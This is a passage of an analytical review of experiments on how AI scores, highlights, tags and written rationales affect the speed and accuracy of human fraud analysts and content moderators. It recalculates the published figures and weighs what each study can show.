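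The score appears to have saved 27.9 seconds per payment, mostly because analysts escalated fewer payments. Amarasinghe and colleagues add 600 seconds to the decision time for each escalation, to represent the senior analyst's work. With data only, analysts escalated 5.9% of payments, which adds an average of 35.4 seconds to every payment. With the score, they escalated 2.2%, which adds 13.2 seconds. Fewer escalations account for 22.2 of the 27.9 seconds, or about four-fifths. The analysts' own time fell by only 5.7 seconds, from 43.8 to 38.1.

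Fewer escalations help if senior analysts are overloaded, but they don't clearly save money. If a $100 payment has a 15% chance of fraud, approving it costs $45 on average and refusing it costs $68. Ten minutes of a senior analyst's time costs only $10, even at $60 an hour, and the researchers assume that the senior analyst is always right. Under those assumptions, escalating is the cheapest option for any payment of this size that the first analyst can't judge. The benefit of showing the score is that analysts escalated less than half as often without losing more revenue.

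The two experiments agree about speed, though less closely than the published averages suggest. In those averages, data only was the slowest screen in both experiments, and the score was the fastest or close to it. But the second experiment's averages include time added for escalations, which weren't possible in the first. Counting only time on screen, showing the score instead of data only saved 14.9 seconds in the first experiment and 5.7 seconds in the second. By that measure, data only was faster in the second experiment than both placebos and every real explanation except LIME.

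In both experiments, analysts spent less time on screen with the score than without it. Practice may explain part of the difference, because they always reviewed the data-only payments first. It can't explain why they slowed down again when they were shown explanations, since those came last.

### Why accuracy moved in opposite directions

The different fraud rates explain why accuracy was much lower in the first experiment. Analysts who saw only the data approved about 75% of payments in the first experiment and 72% in the second. Approving that many works well in the second experiment, where 15% of payments were fraudulent, but misses many frauds in the first, where half were.

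The published error rates allow a correction for this. If the analysts in the first experiment had reviewed a queue with 15% fraud, and had caught the same share of frauds and refused the same share of legitimate payments as they actually did, their accuracy with data only would have been 77.0%, almost exactly the 76.6% of the second experiment. With explanations it would have been between 78.1% and 80.5%, a little below the second experiment's 80.9% to 83.2%. Only accuracy with the score alone would still have been far from the later result, at 72.1% against 82.2%. The base rate therefore doesn't explain the reversal, which comes from one set of about 200 decisions in 2021.

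Those decisions are weak evidence. With the score, the analysts caught 26 of 104 frauds and refused 18 of 92 legitimate payments. With the data alone, they had caught 33 of 92 frauds and refused 17 of 108 legitimate payments. After the correction, the score's disadvantage is 4.9 points with a standard error of 4.7, so chance could easily have produced it. The analysts also agreed no more than chance would predict on the payments that all three judged with the score, though there were only about 25 of these.

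The improvement in the second experiment is based on more decisions, but practice could also have contributed to it. Three analysts is also a very small sample, although Amarasinghe and colleagues found the same effects on decision time after adjusting for differences between the analysts. The score probably did not reduce accuracy in this queue and may have prevented some wrongful refusals.

Few independent measurements exist that could settle the matter. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on the instant-payment system Pix, assumes a median review time of six minutes and notes that no public source exists for that figure. It also assumes that analysts refuse 3% of legitimate payments, whereas the retailer's analysts refused 8% to 19% in the second experiment.

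### Confidence without better decisions

None of the real explanations in the second experiment significantly improved PDR, accuracy or the escalation rate over the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, by about 16 and 14 seconds. The placebos produced much the same decisions as the real explanations, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on the analysts' work.

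Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts, who saw the placebos last, may by then have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. Their time on screen is evidence against this. Compared with the score alone, real explanations added between 4 and 11 seconds, and the placebos added 11 and 14.5. The published average times for the placebos are fairly low only because the analysts escalated so few payments while using them. The analysts took time to read the six extra lines whether or not the lines meant anything.

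The analysts' own ratings gave a different impression. They were sure of their decision on 12% of payments with data only, on 24% with the score, and on over ten percentage points more with real explanations. Their ratings of the available information rose similarly. With placebos, their confidence fell to about its level with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than the data by itself, although the same data and score were still on the screen. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this ability didn't change how well they decided. A company that chose its review tool based on analysts' preferences would pay for explanations that slow their work.

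*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar split in a small experiment on a difficult task. Participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

The results may be poor partly because a feature attribution explains the score rather than the payment. Different methods can also give different reasons for the same score. In the first experiment, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared, on average, fewer than a quarter of their six features. LIME's most frequent feature appeared in 90% of its explanations, so an analyst would soon have stopped learning anything from it.

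In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked to see how the listed features had related to past decisions. They also wanted the interface to use the explanations to make the relevant data more prominent. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested this kind of help on security alerts, apparently with 13 participants. Guidance towards the relevant features raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% and shortened decisions. Much of the gain came from false alarms. Participants recognised none of these unaided, but 53.8% with the guidance. Accuracy stayed at 65.4% with another version of the tool, which participants experienced as two displays, one with every feature and one with only the relevant ones. The study is too small to measure the benefit reliably, but it suggests that feature attributions may work better when they reduce the information on the screen than when they add to it.

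### Confident scores and uncertain ones

In more recent and much larger experiments, a score's usefulness depended on how far it was from the middle of the scale. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people recruited online to each judge 30 statements as true or false. Each statement appeared beside a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in mid-2024. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, compared with a predicted 67.3% without the AI. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the probability indicated certainty than when it was 0.5.

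When the AI's probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, participants would have done better to follow the AI. They trusted their own judgement too much, and 29% of the statements they rated as definitely false were true. At 0.5, where the AI offered no guidance, they were right 62% of the time. The best policy was therefore to follow the AI in its high-confidence cases and give people the rest. Showing people the probability in those cases raised predicted accuracy only from 74.8% to 75.1%, and a second experiment found no significant difference between showing it and not showing it.

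A review queue consists mostly of these remaining cases, so the score on a typical item can't add much to the reviewer's own judgment. It should be more useful on items that go to reviewers regardless of score, such as threats. The exact figure also seems to matter little. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the full range of probabilities with three values, in effect "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

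Newer models affect this pattern less than they affect the number of cases left for people. The same researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the machine alone.

An uncertain score can also make decisions worse. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against a panel of five specialists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's and took 4% longer, but they were no more accurate on average. The probabilities helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made their decisions worse when it was uncertain.

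The researchers attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. A moderator could easily make the second mistake with the Harrowby post. The words "like sheep" may have caused both the score of 0.62 and the moderator's own suspicion, in which case taking the score as confirmation would count the same evidence twice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people can also be too sceptical of a confident score when it amounts to an accusation.

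All of this assumes that the machine's confidence is a reasonable guide to whether it is right, which isn't true of every model. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that confidence scores from one model, Jev, were useful for choosing which posts people should review, while scores from another, Laya, were less reliable.

A model's confidence can even be higher when it is wrong than when it is right. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) tested a model that picks from a list of labels, each with a written definition. Under ordinary labels, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time. When a label's name conflicted with its definition, that figure fell to 24%, so the model was usually more confident in its mistakes. Platform policies often give familiar words such as "harassment"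 a narrower meaning, which could create a milder version of the same conflict. If confidence were reversed in this way, a system that sends low-confidence items to human reviewers would tend to send them the items the model had judged correctly and decide the misjudged ones automatically.

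## Highlighting and tagging the passage that caused the flag

A score gives a reviewer no reason for the flag, so highlighting the words that led to it seems a natural remedy. Researchers have expected highlights to save time since at least 2018, when *Extractive Adversarial Networks* proposed that they could help moderators decide more quickly and consistently. Later experiments support this only in part. Highlights alone have done little to improve accuracy, while tags that show how the highlighted words relate to the rule have helped some reviewers work faster and others decide more accurately.

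### Professional moderators at Snapchat

The most realistic test used professional moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues asked 25 moderators at the social platform Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. They saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule each post supposedly broke, and 800 with structured tags.

The rule text is the same explanation for every post flagged under that rule, while the tags, like those shown earlier for the Harrowby post, are specific to each post.

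| | Rule text | Structured tags |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in decision time | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| No significant change | 52% | 52% |
| Moderators significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Said they used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Said they ignored it | 12% | 8% |

The tags cut the average review time of 18.14 seconds per post by 7.4%, or about 1.3 seconds. The standard error is 0.32 seconds, so the reduction is plausibly between about 0.7 and 2.0 seconds. That range may be too narrow for predicting the effect on another team, because the statistical model accounted for differences in moderators' usual speed but not in how much the tags helped them.

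The rule text saved no time, probably because the moderators rarely read it. One example in the paper is 32 words long and would take about eight seconds to read at an ordinary pace, yet decision times hardly changed. These moderators already knew the policy, and someone in their first week might benefit more from a reminder.

The individual results are harder to interpret. Nine moderators were significantly faster with the tags and three were slower, but all three had started with the tagged posts, and one of them later reported ignoring the explanations. The posts came from a public research dataset, and 48% of the moderators found them different from their usual work, so their first 800 posts probably took longer with or without tags. Calabrese and colleagues varied the order, with each condition coming first for eight or nine people, which largely protects the average from this effect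 but not the individual results. A moderator who began with untagged posts could appear to benefit from the tags through practice alone. Two of the nine who began with the tags were still significantly faster with them.

In the survey, 84% of respondents preferred the screen with tags to the other two. Respondents complained about wrong tags and said they sometimes still had to read the whole post for context. Most saw no way to make the tags save more time.

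### What 1.34 seconds buys

A moderator working without a break decides 198 posts an hour at 18.14 seconds per post. The tags cut the time to 16.80 seconds, which raises the rate to 214 posts an hour, an increase of about 8%.

Everyday moderation is slower than this. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a figure of 600 to 800 items a day, or 75 to 100 an hour, many with images or video. The gain would be only two to four items an hour if the tags saved the same 1.34 seconds per item, or six to eight if they saved the same 7.4% of review time.

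A platform that reviews a million posts a day would save 372 hours of work a day, worth about $6,700 at $18 an hour. The difference in speed between moderators is much larger than this time saving. Without help, the fastest moderator in the experiment averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest averaged 45.03.

### Did accuracy hold?

Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy, either overall or on the posts with wrong explanations. This is a weaker result than their claim that the time saving came without any loss of accuracy. At $18 an hour, the 1.34 seconds saved are worth two-thirds of a cent. If the average error does $1 of harm, a fall in accuracy of 0.67 percentage points would cancel the saving.

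A fall that small is very hard to detect. Suppose moderators are right 85% of the time. Even if a test pooled all 20,000 decisions in each condition and treated them as independent, accuracy would have to drop by about 0.7 percentage points to be statistically significant. For posts that broke no rule, the drop would have to be about 2.3 points, because each moderator saw only 80 of them per condition. To support a claim of no loss, researchers would need an equivalence test, which sets the largest tolerable loss in advance.

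The mix of posts also makes over-reliance hard to detect. In each condition, 80% of the posts were violations with correct explanations, 10% were violations with wrong explanations, and 10% were acceptable posts that the simulated system had wrongly flagged. A moderator who removed every post would have scored 90%, close to the best unaided score of 92.13% and far above the worst, 73.13%. If the tags made moderators more willing to remove posts, their measured accuracy could have risen.

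The correct explanations came from the dataset's human annotations. Calabrese and colleagues avoided machine-made tags because the best model available had an F1 score of 52.96% (a measure that penalises both wrong and missing tags). They created the wrong explanations by altering correct ones. For example, one post quoted an insult about women to reject it, and they deleted the tag that marked the rejection. Current language models can probably tag posts better, but the experiment doesn't establish how accurate the tags must be to save time.

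The reference answers came from crowdworkers, whereas platforms normally treat professional moderators' decisions as correct. Most of the tags came from the same annotations as the answers, so a moderator who followed a tag against their better judgement would often have been scored as more accurate.

### Plain highlights and missed violations

The Snapchat experiment had no condition with unlabelled highlights, so it can't separate the effect of marking the words from that of labelling them. Carton, Mei and Resnick tested highlights on their own in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (2020). In 2018 they had 480 online workers each judge 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each comment, participants chose one of four bands to estimate what share of a separate panel would call it toxic. Some saw a model's prediction, some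 saw its highlights in red, and some saw both.

| Screen | Accuracy (four bands) | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments judged toxic | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 s |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 s |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 s |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 s |

The researchers deliberately chose many comments that the model got wrong, and its predictions were right only 37.5% of the time. None of the differences in human accuracy was significant. But showing highlights without a prediction led to significantly more misses and fewer false alarms. Carton and colleagues think participants concentrated on the red words and neglected the rest. The model highlighted little or nothing in comments it rated as harmless, and participants were less inclined to question a missing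 highlight than a visible one.

Whether that shift is harmful depends on what share of the queue breaks the rules. At the earlier prices of $2 for a miss and $1 for a wrongful removal, highlights would add about five cents to the cost of each item if half the items broke the rules. They would reduce the cost only if fewer than 23% did.

Highlights saved time only compared with a screen that showed a prediction without them. Reading the prediction and reconciling it with their own view added 1.7 seconds to people's review time, and the highlights offset that increase. Without the unaided condition for comparison, the highlights would have appeared simply to cut review time by 16%. A more sophisticated method of choosing which words to highlight also had no detectable benefit. Highlights from a simple list of toxic words, shown with the prediction, gave 51.8% accuracy in 9.88 seconds.

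In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) had people classify research abstracts and product reviews. Highlights reduced the effort but did not improve accuracy, and poor highlights could lower accuracy. Reviewers have much less to gain from highlights on a twenty-word post than on a longer text, because there is less reading to skip.

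Highlights may still make the work less distressing for reviewers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, asked 283 online workers to judge 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian hate. Negative feelings, measured as a sum of six ratings, rose by 1.7 points among those who saw highlights and by 3.4 among those who saw the bare tweets. The researchers found no significant gain in speed or accuracy from highlights. They suggest that highlights let people look at the worst words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, reading this way spares reviewers some distress, but it may also have led Carton's participants to miss toxic comments.

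### What a label adds

Carton and colleagues suspect that plain highlights fail because they don't show how the marked words bear on the judgement. When "like sheep" appears in yellow, the reviewer knows where to look but still has to work out which part of the policy those words match, find the target and connect the two. With labels on "Harrowby" and "like sheep", the reviewer can check the proposed matches instead of searching for them. A saving of 1.34 seconds, about the time it takes to read five words, is plausible for skipping that search.

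Labels can also show that a post resembles a violation on the surface but doesn't break the rule. "Anyone who calls Harrowby people sheep has never met one" might get the same yellow highlight as the insult it rejects. The scheme used at Snapchat has a tag for this kind of rejection, which would distinguish the two.

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) measured how different tags affected 100 people recruited through the online work platform Clickworker, who judged about 63 posts each. Intent tags described what a passage does, such as threaten or belittle, and group tags marked mentions of social groups. A model trained on examples from GPT-4o produced these tags, so they contained a real system's mistakes. Random versions of the tags served as placebos.

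| Screen | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 s |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 s |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 s |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 s |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 s |
| Model's probability | 71% | 31.8 s |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 s |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 points but made decisions 23% slower, the reverse of the Snapchat pattern. Each extra correct decision took about 52 seconds, or 26 cents at $18 an hour. People with the tags would make slightly fewer correct decisions per hour (85 instead of 89) but far fewer mistakes.

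Participants may have spent some of the extra time rating how helpful the aid was, rather than reading tags. The plain screen had no aid to rate, and all six of the other screens took at least 4.7 seconds longer than the plain one. If the recorded times include the rating, the intent tags slowed participants less than the times in the table indicate.

The content of the labels clearly mattered, unlike the content of the explanations in the fraud experiments. Random tags slowed people down even more and didn't improve accuracy. Group tags, which also mark and label words, raised accuracy by only one point, so finding the group was evidently not the difficult part. Labels helped when they addressed whether the passage was hateful. Participants with intent tags were also more accurate than the classifier, which was right 70% of the time, so they weren't merely copying a verdict implied by the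 tags.

However, the 12-point gain is probably an overestimate. Five senior moderators picked the posts from the tagged dataset, including only those that at least four of them agreed on. That would exclude many of the disputed posts that are common in a real queue. The published significance test also compares all seven screens at once, rather than comparing intent tags directly with plain text.

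The participants' experience may explain why the tags had opposite effects in the two studies. Snapchat's moderators knew their policy well, so a correct tag may have helped them reach the same decision sooner. The Clickworker participants were using unfamiliar guidelines and misjudged a third of the posts when they had no help, so they had more to learn from a tag and more reason to stop and think about it. This is a guess, because the posts, tags and screens also differed between the studies.

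### Faster and more accurate, in code search

One recent experiment found gains in both speed and accuracy, though on a quite different task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *XSearch*, gave 20 programmers 20 written requests and asked which of five pieces of Python code fulfilled each one. Half of the participants saw only the code. The others also saw the parts of the request highlighted and linked to the lines that carried them out. Accuracy was 69.5% without the links and 80.0% with them (*p* = 0.03). The average time per task was 143 seconds without them and 89 with them.

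The researchers paired participants with similar backgrounds, but the published averages imply that the group with links had five experts and the other group had three. Adjusting for this makes little difference. With the same mix of experience as the other group, the group with links would have had an accuracy of about 79% and a time saving of 34% instead of 38%. Intermediate programmers scored 85% with the links and 45% without, but there was only one in each group.

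In interviews, people who had worked without the links attributed their mistakes to keywords. They had chosen code that shared words with the request but left out something it required. For instance, one request required code that combined two dictionaries (Python's tables of paired entries) and overwrote existing entries, but a wrong answer combined them without overwriting. The links made such omissions visible, much as a missing tag shows that a post lacks part of a violation.

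Moderation offers fewer opportunities for this. A code request spells out its requirements, and one of the five answers was always right. Each task also took over two minutes without help, so there was a lot of reading time to save. A moderator reads a short post, applies a policy full of words like "demeaning", and has to consider whether the author is joking.

### Links that support a wrong answer

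Linking words to reasons can also make a mistake more convincing. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", 63 students checked AI answers to maths and reading questions. Some saw matching highlights that connected facts in the question to steps in the answer. These students took 47.3 seconds per answer, compared with 62.4 for those who saw the same answers without highlights. They accepted 84.5% of the right answers, compared with 78.8% for the other group, but caught only 54.8% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.2%.

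By these figures, the highlights would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time. If it were right 60% of the time, as in the example queue, they would lower accuracy by 3.6 points while cutting decision time by a quarter. The programmers in the code experiment had some protection against this loss of accuracy because they saw links for all five candidates and could compare them. The students saw highlights that supported only one answer, as moderators do when they review a tagged post.

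Plain highlights have a similar weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined highlights produced with SHAP, one of the methods from the fraud experiments, on comments that a classifier had wrongly labeled toxic. The highlights sometimes marked single trigger words, such as swear words or political jargon, that were not toxic in context.

### When no word carries the harm

Highlights work best when the offence is in particular words. Another invented post, "Funny how the till is always short when the Harrowby lot are on shift", accuses people from Harrowby of theft without using an insulting phrase. A model could highlight "the Harrowby lot", which is harmless on its own, or the whole sentence, which would give the reviewer no new information. It could also highlight nothing, but Carton's participants tended to approve posts with no highlights.

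*Extractive Adversarial Networks* warned that the smallest set of words that explains a model's decision gives a partial picture of why a comment is objectionable. It proposed a method that keeps searching the unmarked text for other signs of a violation. Carton and colleagues used this method for their main highlights in 2020, also tried a version that marked only the most toxic passage, and found no significant difference between the two.

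Tagging the whole sentence about the till as "derogation" would at least show the reviewer what kind of harm to look for. This may be why intent tags helped in *Hate Explained*, whose posts included implicit as well as explicit hate. The tag still wouldn't make the accusation explicit, and *BiasX* (2023) uses free-text rationales to spell out such implied meanings. A tag also wouldn't supply background that the reviewer lacks. The Snapchat moderators told Calabrese and colleagues that slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, and missing cultural context most often leave them unsure in their regular work.

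## Written rationales, alone and beside highlights

The post about the short till never states its accusation, so marking its words does little to reveal it. A free-text rationale can state the accusation outright: "Implies that people from Harrowby steal from the shops they work in." *BiasX* reports a 2023 experiment with such rationales. For a harmful post, the rationale named the targeted group and the stereotype behind the remark. For a harmless post that sounded aggressive, it gave a reason to leave the post up, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate". The screen showed no separate verdict, although each rationale implied one.

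### More accuracy for four more seconds

The 454 participants, all workers on the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, judged the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. The researchers chose the 20 hard posts from those a classifier had misclassified, and kept only posts that at least two researchers considered hard but unambiguous. Participants could allow a post, let users filter it out, put a warning on it or block it.

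Each participant used one of four screens. One showed the post alone, and another added only the name of the targeted group, a word or two supplied by GPT-3.5. The other two added a full rationale, written either by GPT-3.5 or by the researchers after discussing the post. The researchers' rationale is a gold explanation, which the paper calls expert-written.

Expert rationales raised accuracy by 4.7 points overall. The gain was 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and 7.7 on harmless posts that looked toxic, which implies a loss of nearly a point on the easy posts. GPT-3.5's rationales added only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts. Median decision time rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15 with either kind of rationale.

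Expert rationales therefore add a little over 90 seconds of reviewer time for each extra correct decision, or about 46 cents at $18 an hour. If the delay was the same for every type of post, each extra correct decision on subtly toxic posts took about 60 seconds of added time with expert rationales and three minutes with GPT-3.5's. These figures are rough because medians don't reflect the few very long decisions that can take up much of a reviewer's day. At the earlier figure of $2 per miss, even three minutes (about 90 cents) would be worthwhile.

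The trade-off between speed and accuracy looks worse when the length of a shift is fixed. A reviewer who takes 10.6 seconds per post decides about 340 posts an hour, and one who takes 15 seconds decides 240. To get as many decisions right per hour, the slower reviewer would have to be 1.4 times as accurate, which is impossible if the faster reviewer is right more than about 71% of the time.

The paper also gives accuracy on a simpler scale, which counts the two milder options as "harmless" and the two stricter ones as "toxic":

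| Posts | GPT-3.5 rationales that were right | Participants' accuracy with them | Expert rationales that were right | Participants' accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60.0% | 56.4% | 100% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90.0% | 77.7% | 100% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 100% | 80.4% |

These percentages don't fit with the gains above, which presumably use all four options. On subtly toxic posts, accuracy in the table is 7.7 points higher with expert rationales than with GPT-3.5's, but the gains differ by only 4.8 points. Subtracting the 7.2-point gain from the 64.1% accuracy with expert rationales would give an unaided accuracy of 56.9%, which is higher than the 56.4% with GPT-3.5's rationales, even though those reportedly improved accuracy. So the missing accuracy of unaided participants can't be calculated from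 the table.

The study does show considerable under-reliance. Following GPT-3.5's rationales every time would have given the right answer on 83.3% of posts, but participants who saw them were right on 77.4%. Every expert rationale was correct, yet participants went against about a fifth of them, including more than a third of those on subtly toxic posts. Some of this may be honest disagreement about what counts as toxic, since liberal participants matched the reference answers more often than conservative ones did.

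Because the experiment used only 30 posts, its results also generalize less well to other posts than to other people. A different set of subtle remarks could produce a noticeably different gain.

### Why a one-word label took almost as long

Participants who saw only the name of the targeted group took a median of 14.6 seconds, four seconds longer than those who saw no aid. Reading two words takes about half a second, so reading time can't explain most of the delay. The full rationales added less than half a second to that median.

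The researchers attribute the delay to extra thinking. Of the participants who saw only the group's name, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw a full rationale. If the word "Harrowby" appeared beside the post about the till, a reviewer would have to work out how the post disparaged Harrowby. With the full rationale, the reviewer only has to check a proposed answer.

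This screen is also a rough control for time. Seeing the group's name slowed participants almost as much as seeing a full rationale but did not make them more accurate, so extra care alone probably doesn't explain the gain in accuracy from expert rationales.

The control is imperfect because the group names came from GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 mistook a toxic post for a harmless one, the label would have read "N/A", which could have cancelled out any benefit from greater care. Giving unaided reviewers 15 seconds per post would be a cleaner test.

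Labels don't always slow people down. The structured tags at Snapchat saved time, but they were attached to particular words, most were correct, and the reviewers were professionals who knew the policy. A group name alone doesn't show the reviewer which words to look at or which part of the rule those words might break.

### When the rationale is wrong

Two posts from *BiasX* show how much a rationale can help or mislead people. One was a subtle remark about transgender people, which 60.3% of unaided participants failed to flag. GPT-3.5's rationale explained the stereotype, and the share who judged the post correctly rose by 20.5 points, slightly more than with the expert version. GPT-3.5 wrongly described another toxic post as harmless, and only 39.8% of participants who saw that rationale judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no help. The researchers chose both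 posts as illustrations, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested wrong rationales more systematically. They told GPT-3, an older model than GPT-3.5, to explain why a tweet was hateful and then why the same tweet was not. They did this for 100 tweets, half of which had divided the people who originally labelled them. The 2,400 participants, recruited online in the United States, rated tweets for hatefulness from 1 to 5, with these average results:

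| Rationale shown | Tweets labelled harmless | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argues that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argues that the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |

A rationale for a flag normally argues that the post is a violation, so the riskiest case for a review queue is a harmless post shown with an argument that it is hateful. Such arguments raised the average hatefulness rating of harmless tweets by 0.48, more than half the gap between harmless and hateful tweets. Participants also found these wrong arguments more persuasive than the right ones for the same tweets (3.37 against 3.03 out of 5). For hateful tweets, they found the wrong arguments less persuasive than the right ones, rating them only 2.33, but those arguments still lowered hatefulness ratings by 0.39.

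Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-3's explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. This figure is less reliable than the shifts in ratings because panels of three often disagree even without explanations. It counts tweets on which the majority of three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who saw none. If each person had an 80% chance of choosing the more common answer for a tweet, two such panels would disagree on 19% of tweets without any explanations.

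Showing step-by-step arguments for both answers misled fewer people, but the two arguments together averaged 173 words, or about 43 seconds of reading. Of the 300 participants who saw them, 69 didn't scroll far enough to read everything. The results improved further when the researchers excluded those 69, so the length of the arguments reduced their benefit as well as adding reading time.

Results for news articles are similar. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 online workers and 27 journalists to judge eight articles. Participants first gave their own view and then saw a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI, which was deliberately wrong about two of the articles. Some saw the rating alone, some with highlights and a readability grade, and some with a free-text explanation. People had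 prepared all the explanations, partly from the fact-checking site Snopes.

The online workers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% after they saw the AI's output, while the journalists' rose from 88% to 89%. Schmitt and colleagues found that free-text explanations helped the online workers most, but also made them more likely to trust the AI blindly. Both groups followed the AI less when it was wrong than when it was right, and the journalists were better at resisting its mistakes.

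The evidence comparing explanations is weaker than the evidence comparing groups. Journalists were significantly more accurate than online workers with highlights but not with free text. The researchers take this as a sign that free text brought the workers close to expert level. But only nine journalists used the highlights and ten used the free text, and the gap wasn't significant with the rating alone either, so the lack of a significant gap with free text is weak evidence that free text helped the workers.

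*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), which appears to be a second analysis of the same experiment, reports that median accuracy was higher with free text but that individual results varied more. It concludes that explanations did not consistently improve performance. A team manager might dislike the wider variation despite the higher median, because a user's outcome would depend more on which reviewer handled the case.

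The language models in these experiments are several generations old. Newer ones should write fewer wrong rationales, which would bring the average benefit of model-written rationales closer to that of the expert rationales in *BiasX*. The remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, since they will be on difficult posts and in better-written rationales.

### What each adds to the other

A highlight shows the reviewer where to look, and a rationale explains why those words matter. For the post about the till, a screen with both could mark "the till is always short" and "the Harrowby lot" and add the sentence about stealing. The sentence states the accusation that the post only implies, and the reviewer can check it against the marked words to see whether the model made it up.

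Showing rationales and highlights together, like showing highlights alone, should be most useful on longer items. In a thread of fifty comments, a reviewer given only a rationale has to search for its basis. A highlight removes the need to search, but without the rationale, the highlighted remark may look innocent out of context.

The highlight and the rationale can also share a mistake. If the model has misread "like sheep" in the first Harrowby post, both will reflect that misreading, and their agreement may reassure the reviewer. The highlight can confirm that the words are in the post, but not that the model has interpreted them correctly.

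An experiment to test whether showing a highlight and a rationale together is worth the time it takes would need to measure time and accuracy on four screens: neither aid, the highlight alone, the rationale alone, and both. Such experiments are very scarce, and none of the moderation studies described so far has this design. Schmitt and colleagues tested highlights and free text on separate screens but never together. The programmers who searched for code faster and more accurately had links between the request and the code, but no written argument.

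*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested inline highlights and written reasoning, separately and together, in a task where people made decisions about tutoring. Each aid made participants significantly slower. Together they added less time than the two separate delays combined, perhaps because a highlight makes a rationale quicker to check, or because people with two aids skim one of them. Professional tutors and people recruited online took about the same amount of time.

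Highlights and written reasoning both slowed people down. Highlights accounted for slightly more of the variation in time (a partial eta squared of 0.31, against 0.25), although they add no words to read. This resembles the result for the one-word labels in *BiasX*. In both cases, people apparently spent time working out what the aid meant.

On longer texts, some aids do save time. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), 271 people matched summaries to articles, with a three-minute limit per question. Average times were lower with SHAP explanations and with two other methods, called "co-occurrence" and "semantic", than with no aid. BERTSum, a text-summarising method, raised the average time. Plausibly, an aid saves time when it lets people skip part of the text and adds time when it gives them more to read.

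### A summary first, with the passages underneath

One way to limit the reading is to put a short summary at the top and keep the detail below it. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, propose this format for volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit. Their system combines several small language models, which they call experts. Each expert specialises in the norms of one community or in one type of violation. GPT-4o then turns the record of their votes into an explanation with three layers:

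- The summary recommends removing, keeping or reviewing the comment, with a brief reason and a note on whether the experts agreed.
- The key points name the most relevant expert, its weight in the decision and the split of the votes.
- The trace gives the system's decision and confidence, along with the passages that may be the problem.

In the paper's example, the summary is "Review: Hate Speech; Low Consensus", which takes less than two seconds to read. The trace lists a decision to remove the comment, a confidence of 0.58, and two marked passages, "go back to your country" and "lmao". A moderator who can decide from the summary and the comment does not need to read further.

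The summary's most useful feature may be its note of disagreement. A rationale alone can hide the system's doubt, just as a bare verdict does, whereas "low consensus" signals that the case needs a closer look. But the moderator also sees the summary's recommendation before the reasons for it, and that recommendation, like any verdict, could shift the moderator's starting point.

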